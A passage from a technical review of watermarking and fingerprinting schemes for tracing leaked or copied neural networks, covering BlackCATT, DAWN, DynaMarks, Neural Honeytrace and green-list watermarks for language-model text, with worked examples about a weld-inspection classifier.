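where θⱼ stands for all the weights in owner *j*'s copy and Δ is the average change. The coordinator could instead build one shared model and mark it afresh for each owner in every round. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that this tends either to damage the main task or to leave marks too weak to detect. Adding only the change preserves the marking from earlier rounds. An ordinary seller would need this step only when updating copies that it has already marked.

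The coordinator then trains each copy on the triggers. The basic measure of error is cross-entropy, written CE(*j*, θ), which is the average of −ln(*p*) over the triggers, where *p* is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to owner *j*'s planted label. It is zero if the network is certain of every planted label. Ordinary marking minimises only CE(*j*, θⱼ). BlackCATT adds a penalty for mergers:

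*L*ⱼ = CE(*j*, θⱼ) + λ × Σₘ min[CE(*j*, θⱼₘ), CE(*m*, θⱼₘ)], with θⱼₘ = (θⱼ + θₘ)/2.

The sum covers five other owners *m*, picked at random, and λ is 0.1. For each one, the coordinator averages the two owners' copies and tests the merged copy on the triggers. Because the formula takes the minimum, the merged copy can answer with either colluder's label.

Suppose customer 37's label for a trigger is "crack" and customer 38's is "porosity". If the merged copy gives "porosity" a probability of 0.6 and "crack" 0.3, the penalty is −ln(0.6), or 0.51, and training strengthens "porosity". If it gives "slag" 0.9 and "crack" only 0.06, the penalty rises to 2.81, so training pushes merged copies back towards satisfying the marking assumption. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues describe the minimum as choosing a label, as in this example, but their formula applies it to the whole trigger list at once.

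The weld-inspection firm could use this penalty without changes. Its 100 customers form 4,950 pairs, but with five random partners for each copy, it would test only 500 mergers per round. Customers who sign up later are harder to handle, because the firm could train customer 101's copy against the existing ones but could no longer adjust the copies it has shipped.

### Adjusting the triggers and aligning the copies

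A large difference between copies makes the marks easy to read but the owners' updates hard to share. BlackCATT eases this conflict by changing the triggers as well as the weights. Each trigger begins as random noise. In each round, the coordinator calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total error of all the copies, then moves the pixel one brightness level in the helpful direction:

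*x* ← *x* − η × sign(∇ₓ Σⱼ *L*ⱼ).

Here *x* is the trigger, η is the step size and ∇ₓ is the gradient, the list of rates at which the error changes with each pixel. The published formula has a plus sign, which would increase the error the method is meant to reduce. No pixel may move more than 64 levels from its starting value, and the coordinator keeps the old trigger if the new one is worse. After many rounds, the triggers become sensitive to small differences between copies, so the weights need to change less.

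Some networks need a further term. ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, contains batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals according to their typical average and spread. If the copies drift apart, those statistics differ, and an update that helps one copy can harm another. A variant called BlackCATT+FR adds

0.1 × the average over *x* of KL(*f*ⱼ(*x*) ‖ *f*₀(*x*)),

where *f*ⱼ(*x*) is the list of label probabilities from owner *j*'s copy for an image *x*, and *f*₀(*x*) is the list from the average of all the copies. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. The copies therefore learn to behave alike on everything except the triggers.

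The coordinator needs some images for this comparison, but they can be unlabelled and unrelated to the task. In the tests, 500 paintings worked about as well as images from the task. A seller that has its own training photographs could use those.

### What BlackCATT catches and what it misses

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested ResNet18 and VGG16, a 16-layer classifier without batch normalisation, on small photographs from CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). Most experiments had 20 owners, ten of whom took part in each round, and some had 40 or 60. They used 250 triggers and allowed a false accusation rate of one in a million. They measured most miss rates on 100 random groups of colluders.

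Ordinary marking found single leakers about as well as BlackCATT, but it failed when owners merged their copies. The next table gives BlackCATT's miss rates for merged copies that weren't altered further. An owner can leak a copy from any round, but the coordinator may have only the latest triggers, so the table compares results from the latest triggers with results from triggers saved in the round of the leak.

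| Network and round of the leak | Accuracy | Latest triggers: two colluders | Latest triggers: five colluders | Same-round triggers: two colluders | Same-round triggers: five colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, round 250 | 86.5% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Round 500 | 87.5% | 20% | 94% | 0% | 50% |
| Round 1,000 | 87.6% | 0% | 81% | 0% | 55% |
| Round 1,500 (final) | 87.6% | 0% | 54% | 0% | 54% |
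| ResNet18, CIFAR-100, round 250 | 68.9% | 72% | 100% | 8% | 82% |
| Round 500 | 69.4% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 13% |
| Round 1,000 | 69.7% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 1% |
| Round 1,500 (final) | 70.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In these tests, BlackCATT solves the problem of two colluders for finished copies, which are what an ordinary seller ships. Against groups of five, the coordinator caught every colluder with ResNet18 and 100 classes but missed more than half with VGG16 and ten classes. Having more classes makes each match stronger evidence, which may explain part of the gap, but the networks differed too. The weld classifier has ten classes, so the VGG16 result is more relevant to the firm.

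The early rounds are a serious weakness for a federation. Two owners who merged their VGG16 copies at round 250 lost only about one percentage point of accuracy and could not be traced with the latest triggers. Keeping old triggers helps, especially with ResNet18, but it doesn't make the earliest VGG16 copies traceable. It also requires more queries and raises the risk of a false accusation, because the coordinator won't know which round the leak came from.

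Adjusting the triggers more times per round takes more computation but protects copies earlier in training. With one adjustment per round, ResNet18 copies took 255 rounds to reach a miss rate of about one half for pairs. With five, they took 125 rounds, and the miss rate for pairs leaking at round 250 fell from 72% to 43% with the latest triggers. The highest accuracy during training fell from 70.5% to 69.5%.

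BlackCATT simulates only the averaging of copies during training, but it remained mostly effective when colluders instead combined whole layers taken at random from one another's copies.

Pruning and fine-tuning weakened tracing more. The colluders pruned their merged copy, then trained it for five more passes through their combined data. Heavier pruning let more groups avoid detection but also made the classifier less accurate. Larger groups also had more training data because each member contributed some. The coordinator was still likely to identify at least one member of groups of up to three on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100.

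A seller might get better or worse results than these. Customers who buy a finished model may have few labelled examples for repairing it after pruning, but a customer who inspects thousands of welds a day may have plenty. The tests also gave all owners similar data. Data from real hospitals or factories differ, so their updates may conflict more, which could make both the main task and the marks harder to learn. The method requires an honest coordinator, since the coordinator holds every copy and codeword.

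Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues also made triggers from pictures, changing each pixel by at most 16 levels, so that the triggers would be less conspicuous than noise. These triggers were harder to spot, but merged copies violated the marking assumption more often and accuracy fell slightly.

### How adjusted triggers can implicate the innocent

The limit on false accusations holds only if an innocent customer's labels are unrelated to the suspect model's answers. Adjusting the triggers can break this condition because it uses every customer's labels.

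If many customers have "crack" as their label for one trigger, the easiest way to reduce the total error may be to make the noise look slightly more like a crack. A classifier that a rival trained independently might then also output "crack", and every customer with that label would gain points.

Even a modest effect could make an innocent customer much more likely to exceed the threshold. With ten equally likely labels, an innocent customer should match an unrelated model on 10% of triggers. If adjusted triggers raised this to 20%, the customer's score after 250 triggers would average about 83, against the weld example's threshold of 110. The score would exceed the threshold about 12% of the time instead of less than once in a million.

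Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues saw no false accusations when they set the limit at one in a million, but they could not run enough trials to confirm so low a rate. They therefore raised the limit to 0.1. The test never accused the wrong owner when one or two owners were behind the leak. With five colluders, it accused a wrong owner in 1% of trials with 20 or 60 owners and in 4.2% of trials with 40. They also ran the test on 250 independently trained, unmarked ResNet18 models, and it accused one of the 60 owners in 21 cases (8.4%).

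How reassuring this is depends on how the 21 accusations were distributed among the owners. The limit of 0.1 applies to each owner separately. If the accusations were spread evenly, each owner's rate would be about 0.14%, but if they all fell on one owner whose labels happened to suit the triggers, that owner's rate would be 8.4%, close to the limit. The result also doesn't show that the rate would fall to one in a million if the firm set that limit, because a bias too small to notice at 0.1 could account for most of the accusations at the lower limit.

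An earlier setting, with the concentration κ at 100, led to a "non-negligible" number of false accusations against specific owners, although it had worked best on handwritten digits. The false accusations occurred mainly with VGG16, when colluders pruned the merged copy heavily and then retrained it. Retraining restored the copy's ordinary behavior, but most of its marks were gone, so it responded to the triggers as a normal classifier would. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues therefore used κ = 0.5.

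A firm that wants to use adjusted triggers as evidence should test them on many unrelated classifiers, record which customers gain points, and replace the triggers that favour particular labels. A firm that can make more queries could instead leave the triggers as random noise and use only the merger penalty. The theoretical limit would still apply, but the firm would have to train the marks for longer.

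### Making merged copies useless

A seller can also try to stop customers from merging copies. *DeepDIST* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) transforms each copy so that it works normally alone but fails when averaged with another. In the paper's tests, merged classifiers fell to 10% accuracy with ten classes and 1% with 100, which is no better than guessing.

Fei and colleagues use the same idea for image generators. It works because a layer's neurons can be reordered without changing the network's output, as long as the next layer is rearranged to match. In customer 37's copy, neuron 1 might respond to cracks and neuron 2 to pores, while in customer 38's copy they are swapped. Averaging the two copies produces two neurons that each respond half to cracks and half to pores, so the next layer can no longer tell the defects apart.

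Fei and colleagues also flip the signs of some weights and rescale others, with compensating changes elsewhere in the network. The customer's ID determines these changes, which need no further training. If a weight is 0.8 in one copy and −0.8 in another, the average is zero. When two customers averaged their copies, the FID rose from about 24 to 79.5, a severe loss of picture quality.

This defence protects the product but provides no new evidence. The merged generator still matched each colluder on only about 75% of the bits. The defence works because colluders who can't sell a merged copy have to sell an unmerged one, which the firm can trace more easily.

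Colluders can get around this defence by running both copies side by side and choosing between the answers, since each copy still works alone. They could also try to match up the neurons and put them in the same order before averaging. Fei and colleagues transform only one small module in the generator, and their defence depends on colluders being unable to realign that module.

The approach doesn't suit federated learning, because owners who cannot combine their copies cannot share updates either. That limitation doesn't affect the weld-inspection firm, which could train its copies with BlackCATT's merger penalty, then reorder the neurons separately for each customer before delivery. Averaging the copies would ruin the classifier, and if colluders managed to realign them first, the merged version should still be traceable to one of the colluders. The published tests of BlackCATT do not cover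 the two methods together.

A customer acting alone can still fine-tune or prune a copy. Fei and colleagues prepare for this during training. They repeatedly shift the weights in the direction that harms the mark most and teach the network to keep the mark readable even after the shift. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than 90% of the mark's bits were still correct, about seven percentage points more than without this training. Pruning half the weights erased more of the mark but also badly damaged the pictures.

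### Language models in hostile hands

BlackCATT applies only to classifiers. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues suggest that a provider could extend it to generative models by training a private classifier that assigns each output a label. They have not tested this, and a pirate could alter the wording of an answer in ways that aren't possible with a single label.

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* examined ten recent schemes for recognising a language model through its replies and found all ten vulnerable to a host that controls the model and deliberately tries to avoid recognition. The models remained useful to customers after the attacks. The schemes' designers had mostly tested them against ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning on new data. The attacks needed only one copy of the model, so a code that resists collusion would not by itself have prevented them.

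## Marking the answers of a classification API

Suppose customer 37 buys labels for 25,600 weld photographs through the API and trains a surrogate on them. Triggers planted in the firm's own model don't help trace the surrogate, so the firm has to mark the answers it sells.

DAWN, which Szyller and colleagues proposed in 2019 and revised in 2021, was the first watermarking scheme for this situation. The firm deliberately returns wrong labels for a small fraction of ordinary queries. Customer 37 doesn't know which labels are wrong, so it trains on all of them, and a large enough network memorises the errors as exceptions. The firm can later send the mislabelled photographs to a suspect service and count how many of the same wrong labels it returns.

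### Choosing which answers to falsify

The choice has to look random to customers but be repeatable, because a customer who sends one photograph twice and gets two different labels will suspect something. Szyller and colleagues use a keyed hash, a function that combines an input with a secret key to produce an apparently random number. Nobody without the key can predict it. The number has 256 bits, and the firm marks the answer to photograph *x* if

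first 128 bits of HMAC(*K*, *x*) < *r* × 2¹²⁸,

where HMAC is the keyed hash, *K* is the firm's key and *r* is the share of answers it wants to mark. With *r* = 0.004, about four photographs in 1,000 meet the condition. The other 128 bits determine how the firm shuffles the model's highest label probabilities. If the model gives a photograph 0.9 for "crack" and 0.07 for "porosity", the shuffle might swap the two, and the API answers "porosity".

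Changing a single pixel changes the whole hash. Customer 37 could therefore send several slightly altered versions of each photograph and throw away any photograph whose label varies between versions. To prevent this, the firm can hash a coarse description of the photograph instead of its pixels. Szyller and colleagues take the signals in a middle layer of the model and record only whether each one is above or below its median. When they made small changes to marked images of handwritten digits, more than 85% kept their wrong label. But they left this step out of their copying experiments, so those results don't show how well it works in practice.

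### Why a million accounts need 109 marks

The firm first sets *e*, the share of mismatches it will tolerate. The binomial formula used for planted triggers then gives the chance that an unrelated model passes the test.

Szyller and colleagues give the example of an API with a million accounts. To keep the chance of any false match below 2⁻⁶⁴, they limit the chance for each account to 10⁻⁶ × 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶. With ten labels and a tolerance of 50%, this takes 109 marks. A suspect model then has to reproduce at least 55 of the wrong labels, which an unrelated model would do with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Earlier work had estimated that copying their digit classifier takes 25,600 queries, so the firm has to mark 109/25,600 of its answers, or 0.426%. (The paper's text inverts this fraction, but its table is right.) A classifier with 256 labels needs only 27 marks.

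As with triggers, the formula fails if unrelated classifiers tend to give the chosen labels anyway. This can happen in DAWN when a photograph is ambiguous, because the shuffle can move the model's second-ranked label to the top, and another classifier may well rank that label first.

Testing every account is also expensive, because each has its own list of marks. Testing a million accounts with 109 marks each would take 109 million queries, or about $54,500 at the price of $0.50 per thousand queries that Tramèr and colleagues found in 2016. Szyller and colleagues suggest screening each account with a few marks, then testing the remaining marks only for accounts that pass. For the 256-label classifier, five marks per account were enough for screening.

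### Registering the marks and judging a claim

If a firm could write its list of marks after seeing the suspect model, it could accuse anyone by finding photographs on which the two models disagree and presenting the suspect's answers as its marks. DAWN therefore requires the firm to register its marks in advance on a public, time-stamped board such as a blockchain. The firm publishes a hash of its model and, for each account, a hash of the marked photographs with their wrong labels. The hashes don't reveal the model or the marks, but they prevent the firm from changing either later. As an account sends more queries, the firm registers longer lists.

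When the firm suspects a service, it gives a trusted judge the service's address and, in confidence, its own model and the account's marks. The judge then:

1. hashes the marks and finds the matching entry on the board;
2. hashes the firm's model and checks that it is the one named in that entry;
3. checks that the firm registered the model before the marks;
4. sends the marked photographs to the suspect service and checks that the share of mismatches is below *e*;
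5. runs the photographs through the firm's model and checks that its true answers differ from the wrong labels.

The accused can respond by giving the judge its own model. If that model gives the same answers as the service, and its hash went onto the board before the firm's, the judge rules the model an original.

These checks do not stop a dishonest firm that plans ahead. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with DAWN, showed how an accuser can prepare adversarial examples that make most models for a task give the same chosen wrong label. The accuser registers them before the suspect model exists and later claims a match. Such claims succeeded against every scheme tested, including DAWN, and against the model behind Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service.

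The judge could make this harder by also requiring the firm to register its key, then recalculating the hash to confirm that the rule selected each photograph and its label. The judge would still have only the firm's word that customer 37 had sent those photographs. Customers could settle that by digitally signing their queries, but a customer who intends to copy the model has little reason to cooperate.

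### How many marks the surrogates kept

Szyller and colleagues copied six image classifiers with two known attacks. To copy the three small networks, the attacker started with a limited number of real images and generated the rest. To copy the three 34-layer networks, the attacker sent 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and fine-tuned a network that someone else had trained. The last two columns of the table describe a second surrogate, which the attacker trained on the first one's answers.

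| Model copied | Labels | Marks needed (share of queries) | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: surrogate | Marks kept | Accuracy: second surrogate | Marks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | 10 | 109 (0.426%) | 98.7% | 78.9% | 100% | 49.1% | 11% |
| Traffic signs, small | 43 | 47 (0.184%) | 91.5% | 61.4% | 98% | 29.5% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 10 | 109 (0.068%) | 84.5% | 61.0% | 71% | 37.8% | 3% |
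| Traffic signs, 34 layers | 43 | 47 (0.047%) | 98.4% | 97.7% | 100% | 97.3% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, 34 layers | 10 | 109 (0.109%) | 94.7% | 88.4% | 100% | 84.9% | 12% |
| Objects, 34 layers | 256 | 27 (0.027%) | 74.6% | 72.0% | 94% | 71.0% | 10% |

All six first surrogates pass the 50% test, though some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The text puts the lowest retention at 66%, and two other tables give 73% for the larger traffic-sign surrogate instead of 100%. The digit surrogate's percentages in the follow-up tests are all multiples of 1/13, which suggests that it had 13 marks instead of the planned 109. The probability of matching all 13 by chance is 10⁻¹³, which is convincing evidence against a single account but well short of the stated target for a million accounts.

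The marks also work for text classifiers. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) tested them on APIs built on BERT, an early language model from Google, and marked only 0.1% of answers. Surrogates trained on the marked answers were about as accurate as those trained on unmarked answers. They reproduced most of the wrong labels, while surrogates trained on unmarked answers nearly always gave the original model's answer to the same queries.

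### Getting rid of the marks

Customer 37 can remove most of the marks by copying its own copy. It has the first surrogate label a fresh set of photographs, then trains a second surrogate on those labels. The first surrogate memorised errors for particular photographs that aren't in the fresh set, so the second learns the general task without those errors. In the experiments, this left 3% to 18% of the marks. The three larger models lost between 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points of accuracy in the second copying, and the small ones became nearly useless.

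Szyller and colleagues concede that DAWN cannot protect a model from someone with unlimited real data, but argue that such data are scarce in fields like medical imaging. Data are not scarce in weld inspection, where a customer that inspects thousands of welds a day has all the photographs it needs.

The marks that survive a second copying can still be useful if there are few suspects. About nine of 51 marks seem to have survived in the larger traffic-sign model. With 43 possible labels, an unrelated model would match that many with a probability of about 2 in a million. A firm with 100 customers would therefore have only about a 2 in 10,000 chance of a false match, while a service with a million accounts would expect about two false matches.

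A customer can also keep the marks from forming by training the surrogate with dropout, which discourages a network from memorising exceptions. On a small CIFAR-10 network, dropout cut the share of 250 marks that the surrogate learned from 92% to 25%, while accuracy fell only from 79% to 77%. On the larger networks it often made little difference. Szyller and colleagues reply that the firm can raise its tolerance to 80%. But in their million-account example, 25% of 109 marks is only 27 matches, and about seven innocent accounts in a million would match that many by chance. The firm would therefore need more marks, which means giving more wrong answers.

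Customer 37 could also beat a fixed 50% test by buying more answers than it needs and discarding 60% of them at random, which would remove about 60% of the marks. Szyller and colleagues consider this unrealistic because it takes more data and more queries, though at 2016 prices another 38,400 queries would have cost less than $20. The firm can counter this simply by calculating the probability of getting the observed number of matches by chance, instead of requiring half to match. With ten labels, 100 matches out of 250 would be overwhelming evidence, even though they fall below the 50% threshold.

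A pirate service can also try to detect the test by keeping the photographs it used for copying and giving a different answer whenever one of them comes back. Szyller and colleagues found that looking up exact copies took about 30 to 44 milliseconds per query. The firm can avoid an exact match by adding noise to the photographs, and with moderate noise all six surrogates still gave more than half of the wrong labels. The pirate then has to search for the nearest photograph, which took over seven seconds among 100,000 large images. But that search checked every image in turn, and similarity-search software is far faster, so noise probably offers less protection than this figure suggests.

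DAWN has done poorly in independent comparisons. *SoK* tested it and ten other watermarking schemes for image classifiers and found that none withstood every attack. Combining attacks removed all the marks while keeping the surrogates accurate. In *Customized Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks via Label Distribution Perturbation* (2022), DAWN's marks dropped sharply after fine-tuning. According to the paper, this is because the marked inputs come from the same data as the main task, so more training on the task corrects the errors.

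### When two customers get the same marks

Any two accounts that send the same photograph get the same label, because the key belongs to the model and the hash doesn't include the account. Szyller and colleagues describe the marks as specific to each customer, but this is only true if the customers send different photographs.

If customer 37 sends a public collection of 25,600 weld photographs to build a surrogate, and customer 52 sends the same collection to evaluate the API, both receive the same 109 wrong labels. Customer 37's surrogate will then match both customers' registered marks equally well, and the judge will name both. The limit of 2⁻⁶⁴ does not protect customer 52, because it holds only if the suspect model is unrelated to customer 52's marks. Even if only just over half of customer 52's marked photographs are in customer 37's set, a surrogate that has kept its marks will still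 pass the 50% test for customer 52. The 34-layer experiments used ImageNet, a collection that many customers might send.

The firm could reduce the problem by using its logs to find the marks that only one account received, and counting only those. If both accounts sent the same set of queries, there would be no such marks to count.

The firm could also add the account number to the hash, so that customers 37 and 52 get different marks on the same photographs. But a customer with two accounts could then find the marks by sending every photograph through both. At a marking rate of 0.426%, the answers would differ on about 0.85% of photographs. The customer could discard those and remove nearly all the marks while losing almost no training data. DAWN's rule avoids this weakness by giving every account the same answer, so the firm has to choose between marks that distinguish customers reliably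 and marks that customers can't find by comparing accounts.

### Splitting the queries over many accounts

The rule doesn't depend on the account, so splitting a set of photographs among several accounts doesn't remove any marks, and the surrogate still learns all 109 wrong labels. Szyller and colleagues conclude that the judge can test each account's share separately and name every account that passes. But each account now has fewer marks, so to keep the same confidence the firm must multiply its marking rate by the number of accounts. In their example of 35 colluding accounts and the 256-label classifier, the rate rises from 0.027% to just under 1%. For the ten-label digit classifier, the same 35 accounts would raise it from 0.426% to about 15%, which no customer would accept.

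The calculation gives much worse results at the scale of recent copying campaigns. In 2026 a language-model provider reported about 16 million exchanges spread over roughly 24,000 accounts, an average of 667 each. DAWN labels images, not text, but its highest marking rate, 0.426%, can be applied to this traffic as an illustration. Accounts with 667 exchanges would receive an average of 2.8 marked answers, and about one in 17 would receive none.

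Three marks are weak evidence. With ten labels, an innocent account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching all three, so among a million innocent accounts with three marks each, about 1,000 would match. To give every account 109 marks, the provider would have to falsify 16% of its answers.

Pooling the marks across accounts works better. The whole campaign would contain about 68,000 marked answers, enough to show beyond reasonable doubt that a surrogate had learned from the traffic, even if the surrogate kept only a small share of the marks. A provider could also test smaller groups, since about 38 accounts would have 109 marks between them. It might group accounts that share a payment card or internet address, or that send similar queries.

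The API provider has to form the groups before it looks at the matches. Otherwise, it could search a million innocent accounts for those whose three marks all matched and assemble a group of 1,000 with a perfect score. A match for the group also doesn't implicate every member. If five of the 38 accounts belonged to innocent customers, the group would still match on about 87% of its marks and easily pass the test. Szyller and colleagues also propose asking for a verified phone number or credit card at registration to try to prevent splitting.

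### What honest customers pay

DAWN cannot distinguish a copier from an ordinary customer, so it gives everyone wrong answers at the same rate. In Szyller and colleagues' six examples, this lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But at a rate of 0.426%, a customer that inspects 10,000 welds a day would get about 43 deliberately wrong labels a day, which may include cracked welds labelled as sound. Photographing the weld again may not help, because if the firm hashes a coarse description of each photograph, as DAWN recommends, a nearly identical photograph gets the same wrong label.

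The firm knows the correct label in these 43 cases and withholds it, which would be hard to defend after an accident, even though a classifier that is right 95% of the time makes far more unintentional mistakes. Chakraborty, Xing and colleagues (2022) write in *DynaMarks* that false predictions may be unacceptable for cancer diagnosis and malware detection.

Their alternative keeps the predicted label and changes the probabilities returned with it. If the top probability is above 0.9, the API moves a random amount between 0.01 and 0.19 from the top label to another label. It picks that other label using secret odds set for each top label. For example, "crack" might fall from 0.95 to 0.85 while "porosity" rises from 0.03 to 0.13. The top label still has the highest probability, so accuracy didn't change in any of the three image tasks they tested.

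A surrogate trained on the altered probabilities learns the pattern. To detect it, the firm measures how far the suspect's answers are from those of the original model and from those of the altered one, then divides the first distance by the second. A ratio above 1 means the suspect is closer to the altered model. Surrogates scored between 1.8 and 2.6 even when the attacker sent each query 100 times and averaged the answers, since averaging removes the randomness but not the bias. Three independently trained models scored between 0.19 and 0.58, but three are too few to estimate an error rate reliably. The method also works only if the suspect service reveals its probabilities.

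DynaMarks also uses one set of secrets per owner, so it can show that a surrogate came from the firm's API but not which customer trained it. The firm could give each account its own odds, but it would then have to distinguish many similar patterns, and customers could blend the patterns by pooling their answers.

*Bounding-box Watermarking* (2024) is designed for object detectors, which draw a box around each thing they find, and hides the mark in the size of the boxes. A slightly loose box around a crack is much less harmful than a wrong label. In one test, enlarging the boxes by 5% on 2% of objects was enough to identify the surrogate every time.

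An API that returns only a label has no such room for a mark. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2025) use information theory in *Neural Honeytrace* to explain that the correct label already takes up the answer's full capacity, so adding a mark must make some labels wrong. The weld-inspection firm can therefore mark its answers without giving wrong labels only if it also sells probabilities.

### The methods that followed

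Xu, Fang and colleagues also retested DAWN, in a paper they revised in January 2026. The most damaging attack was smoothing, in which the copier sends several altered versions of each photograph and trains on the average answer. On CIFAR-10, smoothing cut the share of DAWN's marks that the surrogate reproduced from 49% to 6.5%, while the surrogate's accuracy barely changed (85.4% to 85.1%). On a set of bird photographs with 200 labels, the share fell to 0.24%. They estimate that proving ownership at that level would take 6.7 million test queries, but their formula gives twice as many. Either number exceeds the marks that any one account would have.

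The starting figure of 49% understates DAWN's strength. The retest assumed that half of all queries came from attackers, so if it checked everyone's marks, about half of them would never have reached the surrogate. Testing each account's own marks should give a higher share. The smoothing result is harder to dismiss. Hashing a coarse description is meant to stop this kind of attack, but Szyller and colleagues tested it only with small changes to digits, and the paper reporting the retest does not mention using it.

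Their replacement, Neural Honeytrace, works without the surrogate memorising particular photographs. The firm makes secret triggers by splicing ordinary images together and chooses a target label. For each query, it measures how closely the model's internal description of the photograph resembles the triggers. The closer the resemblance, the more it shifts the probabilities towards the target label, and it sometimes changes the returned label too. The copier never sends a trigger, but the surrogate learns this trend and follows it when the firm sends the triggers. In the worst attack on each dataset, surrogates gave the target label on 37% of triggers for CIFAR-10 and 26% for the bird dataset. The protected bird classifier was 80.1% accurate, two to three percentage points below the versions with other marks.

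An attacker can also weaken marks by buying answers from several providers and averaging them, which reduces the effect of any one provider's errors. Charette, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation*, found that this defeats most marks and designed one to survive it. The survey *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) similarly concludes that DAWN and DynaMarks can identify a surrogate model made through a single extraction but cannot accurately identify one made through collective extraction.

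*T2S* (2026) returns to marking the provider's own model. It fine-tunes the model so that the neurons that respond to triggers also handle ordinary inputs, which makes a surrogate more likely to inherit the mark. The firm does not have to alter individual answers, but all accounts query the same marked model, so any mark a surrogate inherits is the same for every account. Neural Honeytrace, as published, has the same limitation because all accounts share its triggers and target label. Both methods address whether somebody copied the model, but to find out who did, the firm would still need something like DAWN's separate record for each account. That record is most useful against a customer who used one account, sent photographs that nobody else had, and did not try to remove the marks.

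## Marking the text that a language-model API returns

Suppose the firm also sells access to a language model that turns inspection notes into written reports. Customer 37 sends it 20,000 sets of notes and trains a surrogate on the reports. DAWN marks a surrogate by returning some wrong labels, but the firm can't accept wrong conclusions in its reports. It can instead hide a mark in its choice of words, because a report can make the same point in many different ways.

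### How a secret key tilts the choice of words

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or word fragments. At each step the model computes a score *z*, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each token's e^*z* by the total for all tokens, then draws one token at random with those probabilities. Before computing the probabilities, the software divides the logits by a setting called temperature, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens.

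A green-list watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and others introduced in 2023, changes the odds of this draw. A hash function combines the last few tokens with a secret key and selects a share γ of the vocabulary, often half, as the green list for the next token. The software then adds a fixed bonus δ to the logit of every green token. The list changes whenever the preceding tokens change, so no word is favoured throughout a report.

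Suppose the model gives "fine" and "small" a probability of 0.5 each after "The weld has a", and only "fine" is green. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of "fine" by e², or 7.4, and raises its probability to 88%. If the model instead gives a red token a probability of 99%, the same bonus raises the green alternative from 1% to only 7%. The mark is therefore strongest where several tokens have similar probabilities. But a 7% chance of a wrong digit would still cause errors in many calculations.

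Customer 37 can't find this mark by sending the same notes through two accounts and comparing the reports, because even an unmarked model would word the reports differently each time. The firm can therefore give each account its own mark. With DAWN, separate marks would have let a customer find the wrong labels by comparing the answers from two accounts.

### How a surrogate inherits the tilt

Research on distillation calls the copied model the teacher. Training moves the surrogate's probabilities toward how often each token follows each context in the teacher's text. If "fine" follows "has a" in 88% of cases instead of 50%, the surrogate will learn to prefer "fine" too. It learns many small preferences like this without seeing the key, and anyone with the key can predict which tokens they favor. In 2024 Tom Sander and others demonstrated the effect and called such text "radioactive".

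The inherited tilt is faint because the surrogate learns it only for word sequences that it has seen often enough. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion possible pairs, most of which never occur in 20,000 reports. The new examples also only partly overwrite what the surrogate learned in its earlier training.

The firm does not need to know which notes customer 37 sent, because the surrogate's learned patterns should also appear in new text on the same subject. A surrogate of a DAWN-protected classifier, by contrast, gives the wrong labels only for the photographs it memorised.

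### Aiming the tilt at what a surrogate will learn

An ordinary bonus is wasteful because it raises every green token's score equally, even for words that hardly fit the sentence. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (ICML 2026), Xu, Robey and colleagues instead concentrate the change on tokens that a surrogate model is likely to learn from.

The firm doesn't know what network customer 37 will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. Let *q*ₜ be the proxy's probability for token *t*, *S* the green list and *L* the total probability that the proxy gives to green tokens. The firm adds this amount to the teacher's score for token *t*:

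λ × *q*ₜ(I[*t* ∈ *S*] − *L*),

where I[*t* ∈ *S*] is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and λ sets the strength. Suppose the proxy gives "fine" 0.5, "small" 0.3, "short" 0.15 and "deep" 0.05, and the green words are "fine" and "short". Then *L* is 0.65. Before multiplying by λ, "fine" gains 0.175 and "short" gains 0.053, while "small" loses 0.195 and "deep" loses 0.033. A green word that the proxy considers almost impossible gains almost nothing.

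The formula estimates how training on token *t* would change *L*. Such training moves the proxy's weights in the direction that raises log *q*ₜ, so the change in *L* is proportional to the inner product of the gradients of log *q*ₜ and *L*. Calculating this exactly would take a separate pass through the network for every token in the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that training can move every logit equally easily and independently of the others. The inner product then equals the derivative of *L* with respect to the token's logit, *q*ₜ(I[*t* ∈ *S*] − *L*), plus a constant that is the same for all tokens and so does not affect the draw. The assumption is exactly true if training changes only the proxy's last layer.

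The method also does less damage than an ordinary bonus where the model is confident. Suppose the proxy and the teacher are both 99% sure of the right digit, which is red, and the only alternative is green. At a temperature of 1 and λ = 64, the odds of the right digit fall from 99 to 1 to about 28 to 1. An ordinary bonus of 5 would make the wrong digit more likely than the right one. Xu and colleagues tested both strengths.

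To test a suspect, the investigator takes *n* passages that all end in different pairs of tokens, has the suspect continue each by one token, and calculates the share *g* of green tokens. An innocent model should score close to γ. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on averages of independent random amounts, limits the chance of a share as high as *g* to

*p* = exp(−2*n*(*g* − γ)²).

With γ = 0.5, a green share of 55% in 1,000 samples gives *p* = 0.0067. The test needs only sampled tokens, but the investigator must be able to write the beginning of an answer, which a chat interface may not allow.

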